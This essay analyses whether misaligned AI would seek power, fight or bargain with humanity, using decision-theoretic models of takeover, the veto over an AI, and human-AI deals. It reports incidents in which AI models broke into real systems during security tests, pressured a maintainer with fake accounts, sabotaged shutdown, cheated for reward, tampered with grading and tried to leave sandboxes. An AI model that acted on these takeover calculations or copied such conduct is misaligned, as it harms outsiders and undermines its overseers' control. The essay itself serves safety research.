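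Real AIs won't have random desires like Sia's. Developers keep systems that complete long, difficult tasks, and money and computers help with most such tasks. Training could therefore make AIs more likely than Sia to have goals that need resources, but it could also make them care more about people than Sia does. Gallow is right that we have to find out what AIs want, if anything, before drawing conclusions about their behaviour.

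### When power depends on the goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of what Gallow and Thorstad doubt. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about, taking their probabilities into account. If one position lets an agent do everything it could do in another, and also lets it improve its chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is, then any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose the stronger position and accept at least a small risk to reach it. Survival often comes close to meeting this condition, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and let happen whatever would have happened without it.

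But most real choices involve giving something up, and then it may be impossible to tell which position is more powerful without knowing the agent's goal. Tarsney proves this with two positions, which can be illustrated with ten possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, which gives that outcome a 25% probability.

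| Agent's goal | Chance of success if it rules out one outcome | Chance of success if it favours one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome | 100% | about 92% |
| Reach one good outcome | about 11% | 25% |

An AI might have to choose between a secure but modest data centre and a risky bid for a large one. If it is easy to please, it might choose the first to protect against a few disasters, while an AI that is hard to please might choose the second to raise the odds of a few triumphs. No ranking of the two options by power could predict both choices, so knowing that an AI "wants power" wouldn't be enough to predict which it would pick.

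The problem disappears when the power within reach is close to absolute. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position would serve an agent's goal better, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An AI with a good chance of getting it would therefore have a reason to try whatever its goal, unless it already expected to do very well or would have to give up a great deal in the attempt. In a world of many strong agents, by contrast, seeking power is dangerous and rules out less confrontational options, so instrumental convergence predicts much less.

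This matters for the view that an indifferent AI would destroy humanity, because that view concerns the kind of AI for which convergence predicts most. But even absolute power need not come at other people's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking, so each has complete power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, and an indifferent AI would have little reason to give way to people once it no longer needed them.

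Tarsney's proofs also assume that the agent cares only about final outcomes. An AI might dislike the act of seizing power whatever the outcome, as many people do. Tarsney suggests that someone who knew nothing about an AI's values should think this dislike no more likely than an equally strong attraction to power. But developers do know something about those values, because they train their models to accept human control. If the training works, the dislike could be much more common than the attraction.

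### The human override as a cost

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, avoids random goals altogether. The argument starts from people's standing ability to stop an AI or change its goal, which Clark calls their veto. Suppose an AI would calculate 1,000 trillion digits of pi if nobody ever interfered. It thinks there is a 10% chance that people will stop it, and that this would lose it 500 trillion digits on average. The veto then costs it

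0.1 × 500 = 50 trillion digits.

If everything else stayed the same and the chance of interference fell to 1%, the expected loss would be only 5 trillion. An AI that wanted to plant trees or prove theorems could make the same calculation in its own units. It would not have to want power for its own sake, and nobody would have to estimate how common its goal was. Gallow found no general bias towards survival among random desires, but Clark answers that any goal that requires the AI to keep working for some time is enough to give it a reason to survive.

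The AI could respond by obeying, so that people saw less need to interfere. It could also make itself indispensable, influence the people in charge, move to computers they don't control, or remove them by force. Removing people would be a poor option for an AI that depended on human labour. If losing that labour meant 200 trillion fewer digits, removing people to save 50 trillion would leave the AI worse off, even if the attempt were certain to succeed and used no resources.

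Suppose the AI becomes nearly self-sufficient, so that losing people would cost it only 10 trillion digits. A successful attack would then gain it 40 trillion, while a failed one might lead people to shut it down at once and lose it the 950 trillion it could otherwise expect. Ignoring the resources used in the attack, it would gain on average only if

40*q* > 950(1 − *q*),

where *q* is its chance of success. It would need to be about 96% sure of winning. Below that, it would do better to obey or to reduce the veto in a quieter way.

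For this reason Clark concedes that the argument establishes "an incentive, not a prediction". The veto gives the AI a reason to prefer less human control, but how strong that reason is depends on numbers the argument doesn't specify. If every way of reducing the veto is more trouble than it's worth, the AI has no reason to act on that preference. In Thorstad's terms, Clark makes a strong case that power over the veto would be useful to AIs, but leaves open whether they would pursue it, let alone to the point of catastrophe.

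Clark also extends the argument to some AIs that care about people. An AI whose goal is human welfare can't achieve it by killing everyone, but it might still want to manage the people who could switch it off. Clark very roughly estimates that 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people are such overseers, meaning staff of leading AI companies and their regulators. If the AI added up everyone's welfare, counting each person equally, ruining the lives of all the overseers would reduce the total by about 2.5 parts in a million. The AI would have a reason to manipulate them if it expected to increase welfare by more than that. It would not have this reason if it treated the overseers' freedom as a firm limit, or counted the loss of control as a harm to everyone.

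The most important exception is an AI that values correction. The calculation above treats every intervention as a loss. If those interventions also prevented mistakes that would have lost the AI 600 trillion digits on average, it would be better off keeping the people who intervene. An AI that was unsure what its goal should be could also treat a shutdown as evidence that it had been about to do something wrong. Clark thinks training is more likely to produce AIs with settled goals, but calls this a conjecture. Christiano has argued the opposite, that training could make willingness to accept correction stable.

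### Understanding a norm and acting on it

Thorstad's more direct reason for doubting that AIs would seek power at any cost is that language models understand morality rather well. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone on Earth tumours to test treatments. When Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, it refused to consider infecting people and explained that its purpose would be to save lives and reduce suffering. Older examples of AIs misreading their goals involve much simpler systems, such as one that learned to hoard keys instead of using them to open chests. A system trained on a vast range of human writing can explain why hoarding keys defeats the purpose.

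The usual reply is that understanding a norm is different from being motivated to follow it. A con artist, for example, may understand trust better than the victims do. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for a machine that could describe human morality perfectly and give it no weight. Clark makes the related point that an AI can know what its designers intended and give that no weight, unless its goal is to do what they intended.

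The reply is correct, but Thorstad's evidence still has some value. A language model that receives its task in ordinary words uses its understanding of those words to plan, so better understanding makes a disastrous misreading less likely. Russell's cancer machine is now a less plausible example of how AI could go wrong. The remaining danger is an AI that understands what people meant but has a different goal. GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence against this danger, since the model had nothing to gain by infecting anyone, and an AI that sought power would have reason to give the same answer.

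There is also some evidence that moral understanding can survive training that removes its influence on a model's behaviour. After Weckauff and colleagues retrained models on bad advice, some of the models identified themselves as misaligned but kept giving harmful answers. They were probably playing a character, so this doesn't show that a capable AI would seize power.

### What would settle the question

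More theorems about possible goals are unlikely to settle the question, because the results depend on which goals one counts and how. A theorem about the goals that training tends to produce would help more. Clark cites a step in that direction by Krakovna and Kramár, who argued in 2023 that an agent that learns some goal consistent with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in new situations. But their argument assumes that the agent could learn any goal consistent with its training, and nobody has measured how often training produces each one.

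Researchers could measure this more directly by training many capable models towards different goals, using the methods companies use, and then giving each a believable chance to escape human control. They would vary how much control would help with the model's goal, how likely the attempt was to succeed, and how badly it would hurt people. If nearly all the models stopped once the harm became serious, even when success looked certain and the gain was large, Thorstad would be right about the strongest claim. If most carried on whatever their goal, and more capable models did so more often, the claim would have the support it now lacks.

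The models would have to believe the opportunity was real, since one that suspected a test might behave well for that reason alone. Researchers also can't give an AI near-absolute power as a test, although that is where Tarsney expects convergence to predict most. They would need a way to check a model's motives from its internal workings, and evidence that those motives stay the same as it becomes more capable.

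Even a clear result might not make people safe. If one model in a hundred seized control regardless of the harm, it would be false that a wide range of AIs would pursue power to the point of catastrophe. But Yudkowsky's argument requires only one AI that does so and is strong enough to succeed.

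## Whether an AI would fight or bargain, given its strength and its rivals

An AI could have a reason to seek power over people without having a reason to kill them. It might get what it wanted by threatening them, paying them or growing rich. Killing is one way to gain or keep power, and its appeal depends on how strong the AI is and who else it has to fear.

### Killing as a means to power

An AI that wants control has to stop people from switching it off or taking back what it has seized, and killing them does this permanently. Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* why even a small attack could turn into a total one. If an AI killed only the chief executive who had tried to shut it down, many more people would retaliate, so it would do better to disable everyone who might respond. People who attack an AI have the same reason to make sure it can't recover. However,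 disabling people doesn't always require killing them. Seizing their weapons and communications might be enough.

The motive to kill people in order to win or keep power is strongest for an AI of middling strength. Suppose that mass killing would raise a weak AI's chance of winning from 0.1% to 0.2%, a middling AI's from 40% to 60%, and a very strong AI's from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. Only the middling AI has much to gain, because the weak one would almost certainly lose either way and the very strong one would almost certainly win. A very strong AI might still kill people for their land or sunlight, but it wouldn't need to kill them to stay in power.

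Christiano thinks mass death is more likely to come from an AI in this middling position than from one that kills people incidentally while gathering resources. He calls such AIs weak compared with others that are able to take over. They might threaten to kill people unless they back down, and then carry out the threat. They might also kill people because they have no other reliable way to stop them from fighting back.

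A war could also be hard to contain. The philosopher Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that human enemies often limit their wars by respecting obvious boundaries, such as coastlines or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Each side holds back partly because the other could retaliate in kind. An AI may have no cities or civilians for people to threaten in return, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating artificial boundaries, for example by matching each city to a computing cluster of similar importance, or by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica.

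### War between AIs

Christiano's other likely cause of mass death is conflict between AIs. An AI that slows down to spare people falls behind rivals that don't, and how far behind depends on how fast industry grows. If industry doubles every year, an AI with a three-day lead has about 0.6% more industry than an otherwise equal rival. The advantage is about 7% if industry doubles every month and 35% if it doubles every week. An AI at war might therefore strip farmland, overheat the planet or seize power stations even if it would prefer to keep people alive. It might also kill people deliberately because they worked for its enemy.

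Soares doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage. AIs would also have reason to make peace with one another, since a war would destroy things they all want. People would benefit from such a peace only if its terms protected them, and the AIs could instead agree to divide up what people own.

### The value of fighting and of a deal

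An AI choosing between a fight and a deal can compare what it expects from each. Let *p* be its chance of winning, and suppose that losing would leave it with nothing. If it trusts the other side to keep the deal, it does better to fight when

*p* × value of winning > value of the deal.

Suppose people offer the AI 1% of all resources, and a successful rebellion would give it all of them. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, the deal is worth 1% as much as winning, so it rebels when its chance of success is above 1%. If their value to the AI instead rises with the square root of the amount, the deal is worth √0.01, or 10%, as much as winning, so it rebels only when its chance is above 10%.

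The second kind of AI is risk-averse, meaning it prefers a modest but certain return to a gamble with a higher average return. The table shows the share people would have to offer each kind.

| AI's chance of winning | Share needed if value rises in proportion to resources | Share needed if value rises with their square root |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
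| 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% |

Risk aversion makes an AI with poor odds much easier to satisfy, but with this square-root rule it makes little difference once the AI is nearly sure to win.

### Paying an AI not to fight

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, proposes training AIs to be far more risk-averse than this. In its main example, an AI values wealth of *w* dollars at

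1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*).

This value can never exceed 1, and $394 already brings it to about 0.98. If the AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise, about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. Spread over time at an interest rate of 10%, that is roughly 10 cents a day. An AI without this limit, which valued twice the resources twice as much, would want more than half the universe even if it trusted people completely.

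Developers wouldn't have to hit this target exactly. An AI that was 10,000 times less risk-averse would accept about $3.9 million, or around $1,000 a day, which could still be much less than its work was worth. But an AI that was too risk-averse might prefer the near certainty of stealing $10 to a likely but less certain wage.

The method works only while the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win. An AI that was 99% sure of victory but only 95% sure of payment would rebel however much people offered. *Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges that extremely powerful AIs may be in this position. The hope is to make deals with earlier AIs, which could reveal that they were misaligned or help with research on making their successors safe.

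A related proposal is for developers to find out which unintended preferences an AI has and satisfy the ones that take few resources. Suppose training has left an AI wanting high scores from the program that grades its work. Developers could promise it a nearly perfect score on every task, plus a small bonus for good work, unless they caught it undermining their control. The AI would then have little reason to cheat, let alone seize the computers that issue the scores.

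However, satisfying one of an AI's preferences could give its others more influence. If an AI mostly wants good scores, guaranteeing them might free it to pursue whatever else it wants, whether that is helping people or ruling the world. Developers would need to know what else the AI wanted, but an AI with dangerous ambitions would have a reason to hide them. Guaranteed scores might also make the AI lazier, though further training might correct this.

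### The debate over a negotiated settlement

Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, thinks misaligned AIs would be more likely to compromise with people than to exterminate them. He argues that war usually leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would, whether or not they share any values. Economists often model people, companies and countries as caring only about themselves, yet these models rarely predict constant war. Barnett thinks that if AI transforms the world this century, there is about a 5% chance that misaligned AI will directly cause human extinction.

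Goldstein uses a standard model of bargaining in which, as in the earlier example of a spiteful AI, war destroys part of what both sides want and so leaves room for a deal that both prefer. If a side's chance of winning is *p* and war destroys a share *d*, it should accept any offer above

*p*(1 − *d*).

Critics of Barnett reply that a settlement could still be terrible for people. If an AI had a 99% chance of winning a war that destroyed 1% of everything, it could expect to get about 98% of everything by fighting, so people could get no more than about 2% by bargaining. Housing everyone at Bangladesh's population density would take about 4% of Earth's land, and farming now uses around a third of the land.

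A 2% share would be ample if the resources being divided included those beyond Earth, since an AI could let people keep most of the planet in return for almost everything else. But the AI might want Earth most at the beginning, when the planet's mines and power stations would help it grow. People could also get a better deal by threatening to destroy what the AI wanted. If a war would destroy 30% of everything, the same AI would expect to get only 69% by fighting, and people could hold out for up to 31%. The threat would work only if the AI believed that people could and would do that much damage.

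Barnett is also more willing than many people to share the future with AIs. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he writes that he would be happy to bring unaligned AIs into the legal system and give them some control of the future, as he would human children who didn't share his exact values. This is a moral judgement about which settlements are acceptable and gives no reason to think an AI would offer one.

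The two sides could also fight because they disagreed about who would win. Suppose war would destroy 20% of everything and the winner would take the rest. If an AI thinks it has a 99% chance of winning and people think they have a 50% chance, the AI demands at least 79% of everything and people demand at least 40%, so no division satisfies both. Goldstein expects such disagreements because test scores are a poor guide to how an AI would fare in a war, and nobody has fought a war against an AI. People may also refuse to believe that software could beat them. The AI could demonstrate its strength, but this might show people how to defend themselves. Spite would also make agreement harder.

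### When neither side can bind itself

Even if both sides agreed about their chances of winning, a settlement would be useless if either expected the other to break it. Barnett sees no good reason to expect this problem between people and AIs. Goldstein thinks it would be especially severe, because an AI weak enough to accept a deal today may soon be strong enough to break it.

Suppose people and an AI share 100 units of resources this year and another 100 next year. People would have a 70% chance of winning a war this year but only a 10% chance next year. A war would destroy a fifth of the resources in both years, and the winner would keep the rest. If people attack now, they can expect

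0.7 × (80 + 80) = 112 units.

If humans wait, they might persuade the AI to give them all 100 units this year. But next year it could offer them as little as 8, which is all they could then expect from a war. That total of 108 is less than they could expect from attacking now, so they would do better to attack even if the AI offered everything it had today. The AI can foresee this and may attack first.

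If the shift in power were smaller, the two sides could make peace. Suppose people would still have a 50% chance of winning next year. The AI would then have to offer them at least 40 units, so they could get up to 140 in total by waiting. Goldstein cites work by the political scientist James Fearon suggesting that sides can often keep the peace by bargaining when power shifts gradually, but that sudden shifts are more dangerous. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a sudden shift.

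Some concessions an AI and humans might bargain over would change which side was stronger. Accepting an off switch would make the AI easier to defeat later, and letting the AI improve itself would make people easier to defeat. Neither side could rely on the other's promise not to exploit the change. A device that destroyed the AI's data centres if the AI broke the agreement could help, but only until the AI learned to disable it.

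Small payments avoid part of this problem, since an AI paid daily doesn't have to trust people for long, and people can build up a record of paying. But a company could still stop paying once it had the AI's research, or after the AI had admitted to being misaligned. The AI could also stop cooperating once it thought it was more likely to win a fight than to keep being paid. The same applies to an AI that receives guaranteed scores. Both proposals could therefore give people useful time and information, but neither could make a much stronger AI keep its side of the deal.

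### Legal rights as a way to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Their aim is to protect humans, so the proposal doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious. At present an AI is its developer's property. A company would want to replace a misaligned AI with a more obedient one, and the law would help it do so. Threatening the AI with punishment would do little more to deter it, because it already expects to be deleted.

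They illustrate the danger with a simple game.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI gets 5,000, people get 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI gets 0, people get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI each gain by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked than if both did. A contract not to fight wouldn't help, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Giving the AI a right not to be deleted wouldn't reliably help either. To respect that right, people would have to give up some of what they could take from the AI, so the AI would have reason to doubt that they would respect the right for long.

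Courts can enforce small contracts, however, such as one in which an AI might design a vaccine in return for computer time. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each such trade gives both sides 3 units. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Both sides now have a reason to keep the peace, as long as each expects the other to do so. A side that expects an attack still does better to attack.

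The result depends on how long both sides expect trade to continue. Salib and Goldstein write that an AI which valued later gains less would generally need more trades before peace became the better choice. But if there is a fixed chance *h* that each trade is the last, the expected gain from trading is 3/*h*, however many trades the two sides plan. This exceeds 5,000 only if *h* is below 0.06%, which with one trade a day means a chance of breakdown below about one in five each year. The numbers are only illustrative, and more valuable trades would allow a higher risk. Still, an AI that expected people to abolish its rights within a few years might reasonably attack now.

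Peaceful trade between humans and an AI is also less stable if either side can foresee a shift in power that would end it. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI would stop cooperating once it could win while losing almost nothing and gained nothing from human labour, though they think only an extraordinarily powerful AI would reach that point. If people could see that point approaching, they would have a reason to attack before it arrived, and the AI would have a reason to attack before they did.

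Rights could also speed up the shift, because an AI could use its earnings to buy weapons or make itself more intelligent. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, and deny them rights to privacy and unlimited copying. They argue that rights would still reduce the danger overall, since war is practically certain in their model if AIs have no rights.

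That conclusion is weaker if war is not certain without contract rights. Suppose that without them there is a 30% chance of war, and the AI would win half the time, giving people a 15% chance of defeat. If the rights halved the chance of war but made the AI rich enough to win 95% of the time, the chance of defeat would still be about 14%. Contract rights have a good chance of helping while power is fairly balanced, but they would need to come with strict limits on how fast the AI could grow.

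### Evidence about growth and rivals

The most useful evidence would show how quickly an AI's chance of defeating people rises. If that chance took decades to rise from 10% to 90%, the two sides could adjust their terms many times, but if it took a few months, whichever side expected to fall behind would have a strong reason to attack. Researchers can't measure this chance directly, but they could track how fast automated factories multiply, how long people take to build defences, and whether dangerous abilities arrive gradually or all at once.

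The number of strong AIs and how closely matched they are also matter. If an AI's industry doubled every month, a one-year lead would give it about 4,000 times as much industry as its nearest rival. Soares would then probably be right that any war between them would be short, and people would have to rely on the leading AI's restraint. If several AIs were only days apart, Christiano's fear of a destructive race would be more plausible.

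Several evenly matched AIs could also protect people, because an AI that used up its strength fighting humanity would be vulnerable to the others. But the others would have to prefer defending people to sharing the gains from attacking them. Researchers could test whether AIs from different developers report one another's plots or join them, and whether they can verify one another's promises. Slow growth and rivals that reliably enforced agreements would support Barnett's optimism. If AIs readily joined forces against people, having more of them would provide little protection.

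## What experiments and incidents show about the motives of current AI

No AI can yet defeat humanity or run the industry it would need to do without people, so nobody can observe how an AI with those abilities would treat us. But current systems have harmed outsiders while pursuing other goals, and researchers can change one part of the situation at a time to see what makes the harm stop. A model that stops once it learns that its target is off limits probably wasn't acting out of malice, while one that stops only when it expects the harm to lower its score probably cares more about the score than about the victim.

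### Four break-ins during security tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to retrieve hidden data, the flag, from a fictional company's network. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The instructions didn't list which systems belonged to the exercise, and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products.

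In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 decided to reach its fictional target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. The model spent most of the session trying to open an account, and at one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all of them apparently security firms' scanners. One of these systems leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database.

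The model's search for money is a small example of an instrumental goal. Nobody had asked it to get money, and it looked for some only to buy the phone number, which it needed only for the account. The search was brief, so it doesn't show an AI gathering as much money as it could.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model tested whether its internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped when it realised its mistake, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside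 systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

Anthropic found that the models recklessly kept trying to complete the task even when this could cause harm, and that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no goal beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. Anthropic has an interest in judging its own products mildly, but this verdict was harsher than its first account in July, which treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. It has also agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

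Mythos 5 was trying to get its fictional target to install the package, and the harm to the fifteen scanners was a side effect. But after one of them leaked its login details, the model used the firm's database to look for a way to reach the flag, so that harm was a means. Neither kind of harm required hostility. An agent that pursued a flag this way while controlling a power grid could do far more damage with the same motive.

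### Whether the model knew its victims were real

A model that honestly believes it is in a simulation has no reason to worry about victims. Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, and Anthropic at first took those statements at face value. Its researchers later showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to other copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces pointed to a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly made that judgment in only about 1% of its actions. At one point the model noted that the site "smells like the REAL internet", and then wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would not be okay. It then concluded that it was probably in a simulation and continued.

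The researchers then changed the evidence the model saw and reran it from the point where it was about to commit to the plan. With stronger signs that the target was real, the share of runs in which the model said the target was or might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before. When a line of output stated that the host was live and on the public internet, the model abandoned its original route in every run, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

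This is good evidence against hostility. An agent that wanted to hurt people would have had more reason to attack once it knew they were real, but Mythos 5 held back. It also doesn't fit complete indifference, because an indifferent agent would have carried on unless it expected the discovery to affect its task. The model might have been concerned about the victims, or it might have learned that attacking real systems breaks a rule. Either way, the restraint was weak, because the model strongly suspected harm but didn't change its conduct until it was certain.

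Reminders had a similar effect. When the researchers told Mythos 5 to deal only with systems named in its task, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity gave it a kind of momentum. Christiano's argument about slight concern assumes that an AI would act on its concern if that required only a tiny sacrifice. But Mythos 5 shows that an agent can state a concern and still carry on with the task, even when acting on the concern would require almost no sacrifice.

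### Similar behaviour in other tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found another incident in July 2026, this time in an evaluation that allowed internet access. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. The model deceived the maintainer to complete the exercise, but an observer who saw only the messages might easily have mistaken the deception for personal hostility.

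AISI's researchers recreated the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. They found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

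OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly sought a passing score on their test, and that many joined in partly to help their peers, although they recognised that the attack was unethical.

### Wanting the score instead of the task

Training meant to teach an AI to complete tasks can easily teach it to seek a passing score instead. Developers improve AI agents through reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually a program or another model, scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader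 rewards what the developers want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model acts on what it thinks its grader wants. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both were then given a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If a model ignores the grader's wishes, the grader's supposed preference shouldn't affect whether it keeps the promise.

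The team tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

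The later version was much more sensitive to what it thought the grader wanted. In related tests on programming style, models also favored the grader's wishes more as training went on, but their choices between users' and developers' wishes changed comparatively little. Training therefore hadn't simply made them more responsive to everyone. The trend varied between tests, and the results don't show how often the released o3, which did have safety training, would behave this way.

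Learning to exploit flaws in its tests made an open-weight OpenAI model more responsive to the grader's supposed preferences. Those preferences shifted the model's behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on many tasks with flaws that it could exploit. The company considered this a plausible substitute for an ordinary training run without its usual efforts to prevent cheating. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*, the model attacked internal and outside systems in simulations to steal an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with the process that set its reward.

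The model gave advice on building biological weapons when a researcher asked for it. Such advice could lead to many deaths, but giving it on request is poor evidence that the model wanted anyone to die. Training on one kind of misconduct had weakened the model's restraint in general, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. The danger here is that an obliging AI could help a person who has a reason to kill.

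### What an AI that wanted only reward would want from people

An AI that wanted only a high score would first want people to be satisfied with its work, or to appear so to the grader. Suppose that an honest attempt at a task succeeds 60% of the time, while cheating gets a pass 95% of the time unless someone notices. A pass scores 1, a failure 0 and detected cheating −1. If *c* is the chance of detection, cheating gives the higher average score when

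0.95(1 − *c*) − *c* > 0.6,

or when *c* is below about 18%. If the task is impossible, an honest attempt scores nothing, and cheating is the better bet until the chance of detection reaches about 49%.

This helps explain why so many of the worst results come from tasks with no legitimate solution. It also suggests that rewarding the model for admitting it can't do the task would reduce cheating. If an honest admission scored as much as a pass, cheating would never be worthwhile in this example. Anthropic now trains models on deliberately impossible tasks, rewarding them only if they accept failure and don't try to get round the obstacle.

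A more capable reward-seeker might be able to set its own score. It would then no longer need people to judge its work, but they could still lower the score or switch off the computer that recorded it. The AI would therefore have the same reason to disable people as an AI that wants to calculate pi. Højmark and colleagues also expect that a reward-seeker might eventually try to seize control of the reward process.

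How dangerous this would be depends on how far ahead the AI looks. An AI that cared only about its score on the present task would gain nothing from a takeover that took years, and a guaranteed high score might be enough to make it cooperate. But an AI that wanted the highest possible total score over all time would have a reason to guard the computer indefinitely, much as Yudkowsky and Soares's car-painting AI would guard its car.

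A model might also seek reward as a means to some other final goal. If it expected developers to retrain it for bad scores, it would have a reason to score well until they could no longer affect it. The experiment on promises can't distinguish such a model from one that values the score itself. After a takeover, the two could pursue completely different goals, and the model that sought reward only as a means might no longer try to score well.

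### Self-preservation and unclear instructions

Some models have interfered with attempts to switch them off. In experiments in 2025, Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Several models sabotaged the shutdown and went on working. Researchers at Google DeepMind then tested whether the models were trying to survive or were responding to conflicting instructions. When the researchers clearly told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the interference disappeared in their tests. Palisade later reported that a few models still interfered under clearer instructions.

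The DeepMind result suggests that many of these models were trying to finish the task they had started. A model that wanted survival for its own sake would have resisted shutdown regardless of which instruction took priority. The remaining interference is harder to explain, but the unsolved problems still gave the models a reason to keep running. A cleaner test would be to let a model finish all its work and then see whether it resisted being switched off.

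The replication experiments also leave the models' motives in doubt, because copying either helped a model do its job or happened in situations that researchers had designed to provoke it. In the security incidents, some models tried to end their own tasks. This is weak evidence against a general desire to keep going, since a model with that desire would have had no reason to look for a way to stop.

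An AI that resists shutdown to finish a task can be just as dangerous to the people who want to switch it off as one that values its own existence. Clear instructions and permission to leave work unfinished could remove the first AI's reason to resist, but not the second's.

### The findings by motive

Each motive predicts that different changes would stop the harm, which makes it possible to compare the evidence for them.

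| Motive | What should stop the harm | Evidence in current models |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a task | Clear limits, or permission to fail | Strong. Mythos 5 usually stopped after an immediate reminder of its limits, and gave up its original plan when it learned for certain that the target was real |
| Getting a high score | Making the model think that the grader rewards restraint | Strong in versions of o3 without safety training and in models that had learned to cheat |
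| Self-preservation | A guarantee that the model will keep running | Weak. In most cases the model also had to stay on to finish its task |
| Hostility | Making the model unable to hurt anyone | None in the security incidents. Some models express hostility after narrow retraining, probably as part of a character |

The first two motives are hard to separate, because models learn to complete tasks by being scored on them. Anthropic used classifiers to search Mythos 5's training for episodes in which it recognised a rule and then argued its way round it. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check. This looks more like an interest in the score than in doing the job properly. Højmark and colleagues changed o3's beliefs about its grader, but nobody did this with Mythos 5, so it isn't clear which motive was stronger when it uploaded the package.

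A single model could also have several motives at once, and their relative strength could change with the situation. A model might ordinarily try to be helpful, start chasing a score when a task resembles its training, and express malice after a small amount of bad retraining. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property that a model can have in some settings and not in others. The phrase "the motive of current AI" is therefore rather misleading, and we may learn little about how a model gives medical advice from studying it in a hacking exercise.

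### From today's models to stronger ones

In Anthropic's own tests, reckless behaviour did not increase consistently with capability, so there is no simple trend to extend to future models. Its researchers recreated parts of the incidents in simulations and measured how often each model took a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise, such as breaking into an outsider's system. In a second set of programming tasks, they measured how often the models tried to escape their restricted environment, known as a sandbox.

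| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 was by far the worst in the first test, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, was about as bad as several older models. Attempts to leave the sandbox were rarer in the newest models. The tests were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages are probably much higher than they would be in ordinary use.

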